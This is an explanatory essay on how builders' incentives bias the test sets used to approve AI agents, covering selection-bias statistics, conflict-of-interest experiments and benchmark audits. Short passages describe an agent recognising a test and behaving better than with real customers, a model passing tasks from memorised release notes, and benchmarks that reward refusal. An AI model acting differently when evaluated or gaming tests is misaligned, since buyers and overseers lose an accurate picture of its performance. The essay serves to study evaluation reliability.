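# How builders' incentives shape the test sets used to approve AI agents

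## What is an approval test set, and how does selection change its score?

An approval test set is a collection of test cases that a company or public body uses to decide whether to release, buy or license an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps. A tester runs the agent on the cases, counts how many it completes correctly and compares the result with a passing score. This comparison is useful only to the extent that the cases resemble the work the agent will later do. The people who pick the cases often want the agent to pass, and their choices can raise the score even when they report every number accurately.

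An online shop, for example, might want an agent to answer customers' messages. Most messages are routine questions, such as where a parcel is or how to return shoes. Some are awkward, such as a refund request that the rules partly allow, from a customer who misremembers the purchase date. A software team builds the agent, and the shop will release it if it handles at least 88% of the test cases correctly.

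### The parts of the test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic for teams that test agents, defines a test case as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. A grader is the logic that scores the agent's performance on it. In one of the guide's examples, which would suit the shop, a frustrated customer asks for a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and left the ticket marked as resolved. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. An agent that announces a refund at the end of the conversation still fails the case if the payment system has no record of one.

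The pass rate is the share of test cases that the agent completes correctly according to the grader. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent can pass a case once and fail it the next time. Anthropic therefore advises running several trials of each case.

A support test set needs more than one kind of case. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests chat assistants with simulated customers, has 132 cases built on a shop's written policy. In 71 of them the agent must approve or refuse a request by rule, in 34 it must escalate the customer to someone else, in 12 the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts them, and in 10 the agent must check who the customer is before acting. The remaining 5 depend on whether the customer keeps pushing. People wrote the deciding facts and the correct outcomes by hand. They also chose the proportions, which matter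 just as much, because the 34 escalation cases make up about a quarter of an unweighted score, whatever share of real conversations needs escalation.

### Who chooses the cases, and what a pass is worth to them

The approval test set is usually put together by the builder, meaning the person, team or company that makes the agent and gains if it is approved. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies affiliated with a startup accelerator. In 70.4% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and only 18.5% had dedicated testers. A quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and a third relied on a small set of model examples that someone inspected by hand. This is a small sample of young companies, and large firms may well test more systematically. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports similar results from interviews with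 teams that run agents. In 75% of the cases studied, teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Five teams had built their own set, four of them from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

This arrangement makes sense because someone who has never read the shop's refund policy will write poor refund cases. At Anthropic, product teams and subject experts write most of the test cases and run the evaluations. The company also encourages product managers and even salespeople to add cases, since the people closest to users know best what success looks like, though they also tend to have the most at stake in the result.

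A company whose support agent fails its approval test has to keep paying operators for work the agent could have done. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent that the researchers' company, T-Tech, built, tested and put into service. In a trial on live customers, 80.8% of conversations ended without a human stepping in, compared with 63.3% under the bot it replaced, and operators spent 30% less time per customer. To pass, the agent had to make critical errors in fewer than 5% of the live conversations that professional assessors reviewed, and it made them in 0.7%.

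The shop's case involves more parties. The software team gets its release and the credit for it. If the agent comes from an outside vendor, the vendor's salespeople get a contract, and the manager who proposed the purchase gets a project that goes ahead. The shop as a whole and its customers gain only if the agent really works. On public leaderboards, the reward is reputation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists praise, downloads, citations and institutional trust among the rewards for a top score.

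Builders don't always choose test sets that favor their agents. To compare versions of their agent before the live trial, Stoianov and colleagues randomly drew 500 conversations from those that the old bot had failed to close and a human had handled. These conversations were probably harder than average, so the choice, if anything, lowered their agent's score.

### What the score is supposed to estimate

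The shop uses the test cases to estimate how the agent will do on its target distribution, the mix of tasks the agent will meet in real use, including how often each kind occurs. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because it has to account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark.

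Those wider error bars account only for luck. If the evaluator (whoever chooses the cases, runs them and reports the score) has filled the benchmark with easy questions, the wider population of similar questions is easy too. To see how selection affects the score, we need to know how each real task came to be included in the test or left out.

### How selection shifts the score

Pick a task at random from the target distribution. Let y be 1 if the agent would pass it and 0 if it would fail, so that the average of y, written E[y], is the true pass rate. Let s be the task's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the test set. Tasks enter the test in proportion to s. The number of test cases is therefore proportional to E[s], the number of passes among them is proportional to E[sy], and

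expected score = E[sy] / E[s].

(This is exact if the evaluator draws a fixed number of cases independently, and close enough for most other ways of drawing them.) The covariance of s and y is E[sy] − E[s]E[y]. It is positive when the tasks that the agent passes are also the ones more likely to get in. Subtracting the true pass rate from the expected score gives the bias:

E[sy] / E[s] − E[y] = (E[sy] − E[s]E[y]) / E[s] = Cov(s, y) / E[s].

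Survey statisticians have long used versions of this formula. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, write it in terms of which units ended up in the sample, and show that the covariance is zero on average when every unit has the same chance of being included. Any covariance in a particular sample is then due to chance, and shrinks as the sample grows. *Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys* writes the covariance as the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, which shows when the bias is zero. The score of the shop's agent has no bias if all tasks are equally likely to get in, if the agent passes all or none of them, or if a task's chance of getting in is uncorrelated with whether the agent passes it. For example, including too many messages from Tuesdays doesn't bias the score if the agent does equally well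 on messages from other days.

Difficulty is another matter. Suppose that easy tasks make up 80% of what the shop's customers ask and the agent passes 95% of them, while hard tasks make up the other 20% and it passes half. Its true pass rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, two points short of the bar. Now suppose that hard tasks enter the test set half as readily as easy ones. For a month with 100,000 conversations, the expected numbers might look like this:

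| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations the agent would pass | 76,000 | 10,000 | 86,000 (86%) |
| Inclusion probability | 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Test cases | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Test cases passed | 760 | 50 | 810 (90%) |

The formula gives the same answer. E[s] is 0.009 and E[sy] is 0.0081, so the covariance is 0.0081 − 0.009 × 0.86 = 0.00036, and dividing by 0.009 gives 0.04. The agent scores 90% and is approved. The shop expects 10,000 failed conversations a month but gets 14,000.

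A smaller change than this is enough to alter the decision. The score rises above 88% once hard cases make up less than about 15.6% of the test set. In a set of 100 cases, that means 15 hard ones instead of the 20 that would match real use. Someone looking through the set would be unlikely to notice that five hard cases were missing.

Selection can also make the score too low. Anthropic suggests that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which is sensible advice for finding out what to fix. But the score on such a set can underestimate the pass rate in use. If hard tasks were twice as likely as easy ones to enter the shop's test set, the expected score would be 80%, six points too low.

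An evaluator who knows the inclusion probabilities can correct the score by giving each case a weight of 1/s. In the table, each hard case would count twice as much as an easy one, and the weighted score would be (760 + 2 × 50) / (800 + 2 × 100), or 86% again. But nobody knows s for a set that people put together by judgement, and no weight exists for a kind of task that had no chance of being included.

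### Why more cases do not help

A bigger test reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to the covariance, because cases chosen in the same way have the same bias. The table shows this for the shop's agent, whose true pass rate is 86%, as the test grows. The interval is the usual 95% error bar around a score of 90%, calculated as if the cases were a random sample.

| Test cases | 95% interval around 90% | Chance of reaching 88% with randomly drawn cases | Chance of reaching 88% with the tilted set |
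|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 34% | 80% |
| 400 | 87.1% to 92.9% | 14% | 92% |
| 2,500 | 88.8% to 91.2% | 0.2% | more than 99.9% |

A larger test makes the shop more certain to turn down an agent that falls short if the cases are random, but more certain to approve it if the cases are tilted in its favor. With 100 tilted cases, the interval is still wide enough to include the agent's true score, but with 400 it is too narrow.

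In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on real ratings. They used a dataset in which people had scored every reply they received from a set of language models, on a scale from 1 to 100, so the true average was known. People gave an average of 81.7 to the replies they chose to continue with and 54.1 to the rest. The researchers then drew samples that included chosen replies at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, and estimated satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. This selection is nearly as strong as the shop's, though here it makes the systems look worse. Over 100 repetitions at each sample size, the bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less often than 95% of the time. They also point out that the graded cases alone cannot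 reveal the problem. In the shop's case, 810 passes out of 900 look the same whether or not someone left out a hundred hard conversations.

Another way to express the loss is to give the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, works this out for COVID-19 testing in New York State. If people at higher risk are slightly more likely to get tested, with a correlation of only 0.005 between being tested and being positive, then 10,000 tests estimate the state's infection rate only as accurately as 20 random ones. For the shop's agent, a bias of four points equals the typical error of a random sample of about 75 conversations, so a test with that bias is no more accurate than such a sample, whether it has 900 cases or 90,000.

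This happened in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the US. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first doses. The largest survey recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. That estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people would have been. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed within roughly four points of the official count.

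Reinhart and Tibshirani, members of Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, after which the Facebook survey is named, objected to this analysis in *Big data, big problems* (2021). Their first complaint was that the framework judges a survey only by how well it estimates a population average, when the survey had other purposes. That is a fair defence of a survey meant to track trends, but it doesn't help the shop, because a pass rate compared with an 88% bar is an estimate of a population average. Their other complaint, that the framework leaves no room for measurement error, applies fully here, because y in the covariance formula is the grader's decision, which can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. After researchers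 corrected the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The shop's four points are small next to an error of that size, but they would remain even with a flawless grader.

### Selection, gaming and fraud

Favourable selection means over-representing the test cases an agent handles well, whether or not anyone intends to, and the formula applies either way. An engineer who deletes hard cases to save a launch and one who copies cases from a folder that happens to contain few hard ones can get the same 90% score. Meng heads his slides with selection bias "intentional or unintentional" and lists seven ways it can occur without anyone wanting to cherry-pick.

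Fraud requires a false statement. The shop's evaluator would commit it by reporting 90% after counting 86%, or by calling hand-picked cases a random sample. With favourable selection, the 810 passes are real and anyone can recount them. Favourable selection comes close to fraud when an evaluator knows that the set is too easy and lets the buyer believe it is typical. Otherwise, there may be no lie, and an auditor who checks only whether the figures are true will find nothing wrong.

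Gaming a test means using knowledge of how it works to tailor the product, or what is submitted, to it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then, so its diesel cars passed in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. That was also fraud, but not all gaming is. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. That was a deliberate choice about which models to submit, and the test cases could still have been representative.

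Training on test data also raises the score. If the shop's test conversations and their correct outcomes end up in the agent's training data, the agent can repeat memorised answers, and its pass rate on those cases no longer matches its pass rate on new cases of the same kind. This can happen by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of text. The usual defence is a hidden test set, which the builder cannot see before the test. NIST announced such a testing programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the test set prevents memorisation, but whoever writes the cases still decides how many of them are hard.

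A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The shop's simulated customers might have no order history, or write more neatly than real ones, and an agent that notices this could follow the refund policy more strictly than it does with the public. A model could learn to do this in training without anyone asking for it, whereas people programmed Volkswagen's cars to behave differently in tests. The score would then be too high even if the test used a random sample of real tasks and graded them without error, because the agent would behave better in the test than with customers.

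## Can wanting a pass bias someone who is trying to be fair?

The engineers who pick the shop's test cases may be biased even if they sincerely want a representative set. Experiments on auditors, negotiators and law students suggest that people who work for one side tend to judge evidence in that side's favor, even when a researcher pays them to be accurate. The strength of this bias is less certain. The participants also judged evidence that someone else had selected, whereas the engineers select the test cases themselves.

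### Auditors and their clients

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company hires and pays the auditor. A builder that tests its own agent for a buyer has a similar conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on how such a conflict affects judgement. The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years in the job. Nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers.

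Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a chain of sports shops sells one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships, and counts all $1.28 million in fees as income in the year members paid. The auditor had to say whether to accept this and how much income the chain should have reported. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an investor considering buying into it.

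Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. If the role made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time (p = .037). The auditors' own figures also favoured the company when it was their client, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = .081). The test statistic printed beside that p-value corresponds to about .046, so one of the two must be a misprint.

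A gap of eight points is less than half a case per auditor, but a real client might well have more influence. The two groups differed only in a few words on paper, and nobody had to face a client. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

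However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it could not show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's auditors were too strict. Also, in two of the five cases, only the investor's auditors were asked for an "objective" appraisal.

### Paying for an honest estimate

The auditors earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so some may have just been acting out their role. In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues paid for accuracy. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: the buyer of a small company, the seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same report on the company. The agents advised their clients on the company's value, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

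Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The experimenter asked the agents to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs would earn an extra $3.

Sellers' agents put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The researchers paid some agents a fixed $9, and others $3 plus either an amount that depended on the sale price or up to $10 that the client could award afterwards as "future business". The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee, who had nothing to gain from a slanted figure, gave valuations that favoured their client. But there were only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment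 could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

Pay did affect what agents told their clients. About half of those on a fixed fee or a share of the outcome endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. But two-thirds of the changes this last group suggested went further in the client's direction, so their lower endorsement rate wasn't a sign of independence.

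The third experiment, with another 112 people, tested the effect of personal closeness. Every agent received a fixed $9. Some never met their client, some sat next to the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Again the private valuations differed by role, and closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their client leaned towards that client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .11). The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, with payment for accuracy, and these were even further apart than their agents' valuations, at $11.0 million and $18.4 million.

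Moore and colleagues asked the agents how much their role had shifted their private figure. The last row of the table is the sum of the average shifts the two sides reported.

| Agents' private valuations | Pay experiment | Closeness experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Actual gap | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
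| Gap according to the agents | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

### Do people believe their own slanted estimates?

An agent who knew their private figure was $3 million too high could have subtracted $3 million and improved their chance of a bonus. Most agents evidently didn't correct enough, which suggests they thought their figures were about right. They knew their role had some influence, because in the pay experiment they rated their own bias at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated the bias in dollars, and people who underestimate a bias will correct too little for it.

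This still does not prove that they were unaware. The bonus was only $3, and some agents may have given it up rather than contradict the advice they had just given a client. Moore and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. That is plausible, but it concerns how much the bias matters in practice, not what the agents believed. An agent might also have known that the figure was badly slanted without knowing what a neutral one would be.

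A side bet gives a little more evidence. Agents could double the bonus to $6 by accepting a narrower target, within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the closeness experiment, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents had come that close. Agents with accurate figures were no more likely to bet than the others. This looks like overconfidence, but taking the bet doesn't require much confidence, because it makes sense for anyone who thinks they are at least half as likely to hit the narrow target as the wide one.

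Asking the shop's engineers to be fair will not be enough, whether they are wholly unaware of their bias or only underestimate it.

### Taking a side before seeing the evidence

If people slant their reading of the evidence, it should matter whether they take a side before or after they read it. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein tested this with colleagues in 1995, using a lawsuit. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe the design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. They negotiated over real money and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to agree, the settlement would be the amount awarded by a judge who had read the same pages. Before negotiating, each participant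 guessed the judge's award, and earned $1 if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and made their guess. Both groups had the same incentives during the negotiation, so any difference between them must come from the reading and guessing stage. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often.

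*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Telling participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce it, since they expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case did reduce the bias.

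*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the new data, gave most of the credibility to the model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success because the direction was the same and they found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole link between knowing one's role and failing to settle. That verdict is generous, because although the 1995 result probably has the right sign, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

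The evidence for biased predictions is stronger than the evidence for failed negotiations. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or sit as a judge. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had received their role less than an hour earlier.

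Spamann also showed some of the students a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. The margin of error on the first figure was also 26 points, so the reminder could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is what one would see if 70% of the students were unaffected, so it doesn't mean that everyone was biased.

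These students had no financial stake, and neither did the agents on a fixed fee. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", and notes that the bias lasts after people give up the role and any reason to favor it. One explanation is that people arrange the evidence into a coherent story while they argue a case, and keep believing it afterward. If so, the shop could cancel its engineers' launch bonus and still get a biased test set, because the engineers have spent months on the agent's side.

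### How a preference affects judgement

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer a broader account, moral seduction theory, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). According to this theory, most professionals with a conflict of interest never decide to slant their conclusions. Pressures build up gradually, and people don't notice how far their judgment has shifted. If so, a sincere denial is poor evidence of neutrality. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, may well have believed what he told the US securities regulator in 2000: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

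The bias comes partly from memory. People who have argued for a view recall the arguments for it more easily, so they give those arguments too much weight when they later try to be neutral. An engineer at the shop who has spent months improving the agent's answers about late parcels and showing them to managers will easily think of more conversations about late parcels.

People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of how people ask "Can I believe it?" when they want to believe something and "Must I believe it?" when they don't. If the engineer finds a conversation that the agent would fail, they might ask whether the customer was typical, whether the refund policy has changed since then, and whether the complaint was serious.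 These are sensible questions, but asking them only about the failures makes the test set easier.

Both habits have more influence when the standard is ambiguous. If the shop's policy limits refunds to $100 and the agent pays out $150, the agent has failed, however much someone wants it to pass. But no rule decides whether an angry customer with three overlapping complaints is "representative". Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman deliberately chose cases where the accounting rules were unclear, and Moore and Loewenstein argue that ethical lapses usually start with small decisions where professional principles are ambiguous. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias in the lawsuit experiments to selective evaluation of information. Even counting can be ambiguous. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues describe, Princeton and Dartmouth students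 watched a football game between their colleges, and each side's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other side's supporters did.

In moral seduction theory, small compromises can also escalate. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year and accepts something slightly worse the next, because objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues hypothesize that this is how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought down the auditing firm. This is plausible, but the experiments lasted only about an hour and could not test it.

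The auditor experiment tested another part of the theory, the claim by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues that people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. Half the participants worked out their own figures before seeing the client's, which should have made them stricter if the claim were true. Doing so made no detectable difference.

### Would experience or higher stakes help?

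Professionals might learn to resist the bias. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* (Guiral, Rodgers and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which European auditors considered whether a client could stay in business. Auditors often hesitate to give a warning because it may frighten lenders and make the company fail. Guiral and colleagues found that expertise reduced unconscious bias in the auditors' reports. Problem-solving ability strengthened their role as public watchdogs, and experience with this task made them less afraid of causing the failure they predicted.

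In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, by contrast, neither age nor years of auditing affected the results. The two findings are compatible if practice at a specific judgement helps but time in the profession does not. The shop's engineers may have years of experience building agents but almost none drawing up a representative sample of customer conversations.

Participants in the experiments also didn't risk a lawsuit, a lost licence or a damaged reputation, as professionals do. Moore and colleagues call the absence of any threat of punishment perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results elsewhere. They doubt that such threats would cancel the bias, because a client's displeasure is immediate and certain while a penalty is distant and unlikely. A builder that tests its own agent is in much the same position. A failed test delays the launch right away, but complaints about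 a weak agent arrive months later and may never be traced to the choice of test cases.

### From judging cases to choosing them

None of these experiments measured how people choose test cases. The auditors, agents and law students all received a fixed set of facts, and the researchers recorded how they interpreted them. To measure the choice of cases, an experiment would have to give people a large pool of customer conversations, assign some of them at random to the builder's side, and compare the difficulty of the test sets they chose. It seems likely that the bias would carry over, though this is an inference. Deciding whether a conversation is typical is also a judgement about ambiguous evidence, and software testers show a similar bias when they prefer tests that confirm a program works.

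The nearest evidence comes from pay negotiations. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania bargain over salaries, each side points to other school districts it considers comparable. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, predicted that the districts on the unions' lists would pay more than those on the boards' lists, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists were further apart. Survey and field data supported both predictions. A list of comparable districts is much like a test set, because whoever chooses the districts also determines their average salary. But as Autor notes, the negotiators may have named districts tactically, and this was not an experiment, so something else could explain both the lists and the strikes.

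Building a test set takes several decisions, and a small bias in each can change whether an agent passes. The auditors' eight-point gap gives a rough guide to the size of the bias. Suppose the shop starts with 80 easy and 20 hard conversations, the same mix as in real use. If a preference for passing leads the engineers to drop 8% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, the agent's expected score rises from 86% to 86.6%, still short of the 88% bar. If they drop another 8% of the remaining hard ones at each of three further steps, the expected score reaches 88.2%, and the agent is more likely to pass than to fail.

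## At which steps of building a test set can the preference enter?

Dropping hard conversations is only one way the shop's engineers can make their test easier. They also decide what the test covers, where the cases come from, how to grade them, how the simulated customers behave, how many attempts the agent gets, when to stop testing and what score is good enough. At each step, they can have sensible reasons for a choice that also raises the score, so a preference for passing can influence the choice without anyone noticing.

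### Defining the scope and finding cases

The engineers start by deciding what the agent is for. They might leave out complaints about several orders at once because the first version won't handle them. This is correct if the shop's software sends such complaints straight to a person. But if customers can still bring them to the agent, these tasks have an inclusion probability of zero, and the score is too high. If the engineers ruled every hard task out of scope, the shop's agent would score 95% in the test but complete only 86% of real conversations.

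The scope also includes how many requests the agent should refuse. τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers, contains some deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. In the retail part, only 6% of the tasks are impossible. Refusals are worth testing, but adding more impossible tasks raises the score of any agent that tends to refuse.

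Next, the engineers need cases with a known correct outcome. The easiest to find are product demonstrations, examples from the help pages and tickets that an operator closed quickly, and most of these will be easy for the agent too. Coding benchmarks have a similar limit. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs in open-source Python projects and grades an agent's attempt with the tests that came with the programmers' fix, so it excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix.

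Other sources of test cases lower the score. Cases from customer complaints are harder than average, and cases from experts can be unfair. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that experts often leave context out of the instructions because they take it for granted. The agent then fails because it lacks information that any colleague of the expert would have had.

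### Dropping cases that look broken

When the engineers run the agent, some failures are caused by errors in the test. A customer might ask about an order that isn't in the simulated database, or the grader might require a phrase that isn't in the policy. Engineers are right to delete such cases, but they tend to look for them among the failures, because those are the results they need to explain.

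Suppose the agent passes 140 of 200 cases and fails 60, and a fifth of the cases in each group are flawed. For example, the grader for a passed case might check that the agent paid a refund but not whether the customer was entitled to one.

| | Passes kept | Failures kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Review of failures only | 140 | 48 | 140/188 = 74.5% |
| Review of both groups | 112 | 48 | 112/160 = 70% |

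Reviewing only the failures adds 4.5 points to the score. All 12 deletions are justified, so an auditor would agree with them. The error comes from the 28 flawed passes that nobody reviewed. For the shop's agent, deleting a fifth of the failures and none of the passes would raise the score from 86% to 88.5%, just over the bar.

The gap is wider if the engineers correct the verdicts instead of deleting the cases. If every flaw had produced a wrong verdict, correcting only the wrong failures would give 152 passes out of 200, or 76%. Correcting the wrong passes as well would give 124, or 62%.

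Reviewing failures first still makes sense. There are usually fewer of them, they show what to fix in the agent, and they include most of the cases where the test is too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details the task never states. In SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, the models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

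A review of failures won't find tests that are too lenient, because those tests produce passes. The engineers therefore also need a random sample of passes, reviewed by the same people with the same questions. The sample needn't be large. If they reviewed 60 of the 140 passes and found 12 flawed, they could estimate that between 17 and 39 of all 140 were flawed. Removing the flawed cases from both the passes and the failures would then give a pass rate between 68% and 72%, which rules out 74.5%. If all the sampled passes were sound, 74.5% would be about right.

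Developers also drop cases because reviewers disagree about the correct answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, cite a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and developers often excluded the borderline cases. Excluding these cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also raises the score, since a case that divides experts is likely to be hard for an agent.

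An evaluator can at least report how much an exclusion could change scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, discloses on its results page *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all the other tasks and none of these. The real effect should be much smaller, because models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

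### How OpenAI filtered and audited SWE-bench Verified

AI companies used SWE-bench Verified for two years to compare coding agents. In each task, the agent receives a program's code and a report of a problem, and writes a patch (a change to the code). Tests that the agent can't see then check whether the patch works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company made the set with the original benchmark's creators. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers for each task. They rated each task for two problems that can make it unfair to the agent, a vague problem report and tests that might reject valid solutions. Developers who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could say so only in a free-text field for other major problems. One developer's serious objection was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the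 tasks were removed. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark, and it solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the new one.

OpenAI anticipated the charge that it had inflated the scores. It grouped the tasks by how long a programmer would need to fix them and showed that scores had also risen within groups. If the filter had only replaced long tasks with short ones, scores within each group would have stayed the same. This is a good answer to that charge. But two tasks that take a programmer an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and working from a vague report is part of a programmer's job. The comparison also doesn't show whether the remaining tests are too lenient.

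Two other facts count in OpenAI's favour. It kept as many of the longest tasks as it could, which lowers the score. It also used the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and for that purpose a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high.

The filter left more flaws than people expected. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, largely because three people had checked each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked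 for features that the report didn't specify.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and it reports no matching review of the other 362. The 59.4% figure therefore applies only to the reviewed tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate even if all the others are sound.

The choice suited OpenAI's question, which was whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of deleting the 82 tasks and announcing better results. Deleting them would have raised the score of a model that failed all 82 from 80.9%, the best result at the time, to about 97%. OpenAI stopped partly because it had evidence that scores were too high. This evidence came from suspicious passes, so a review of failures would have missed it. The company's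 GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem report did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

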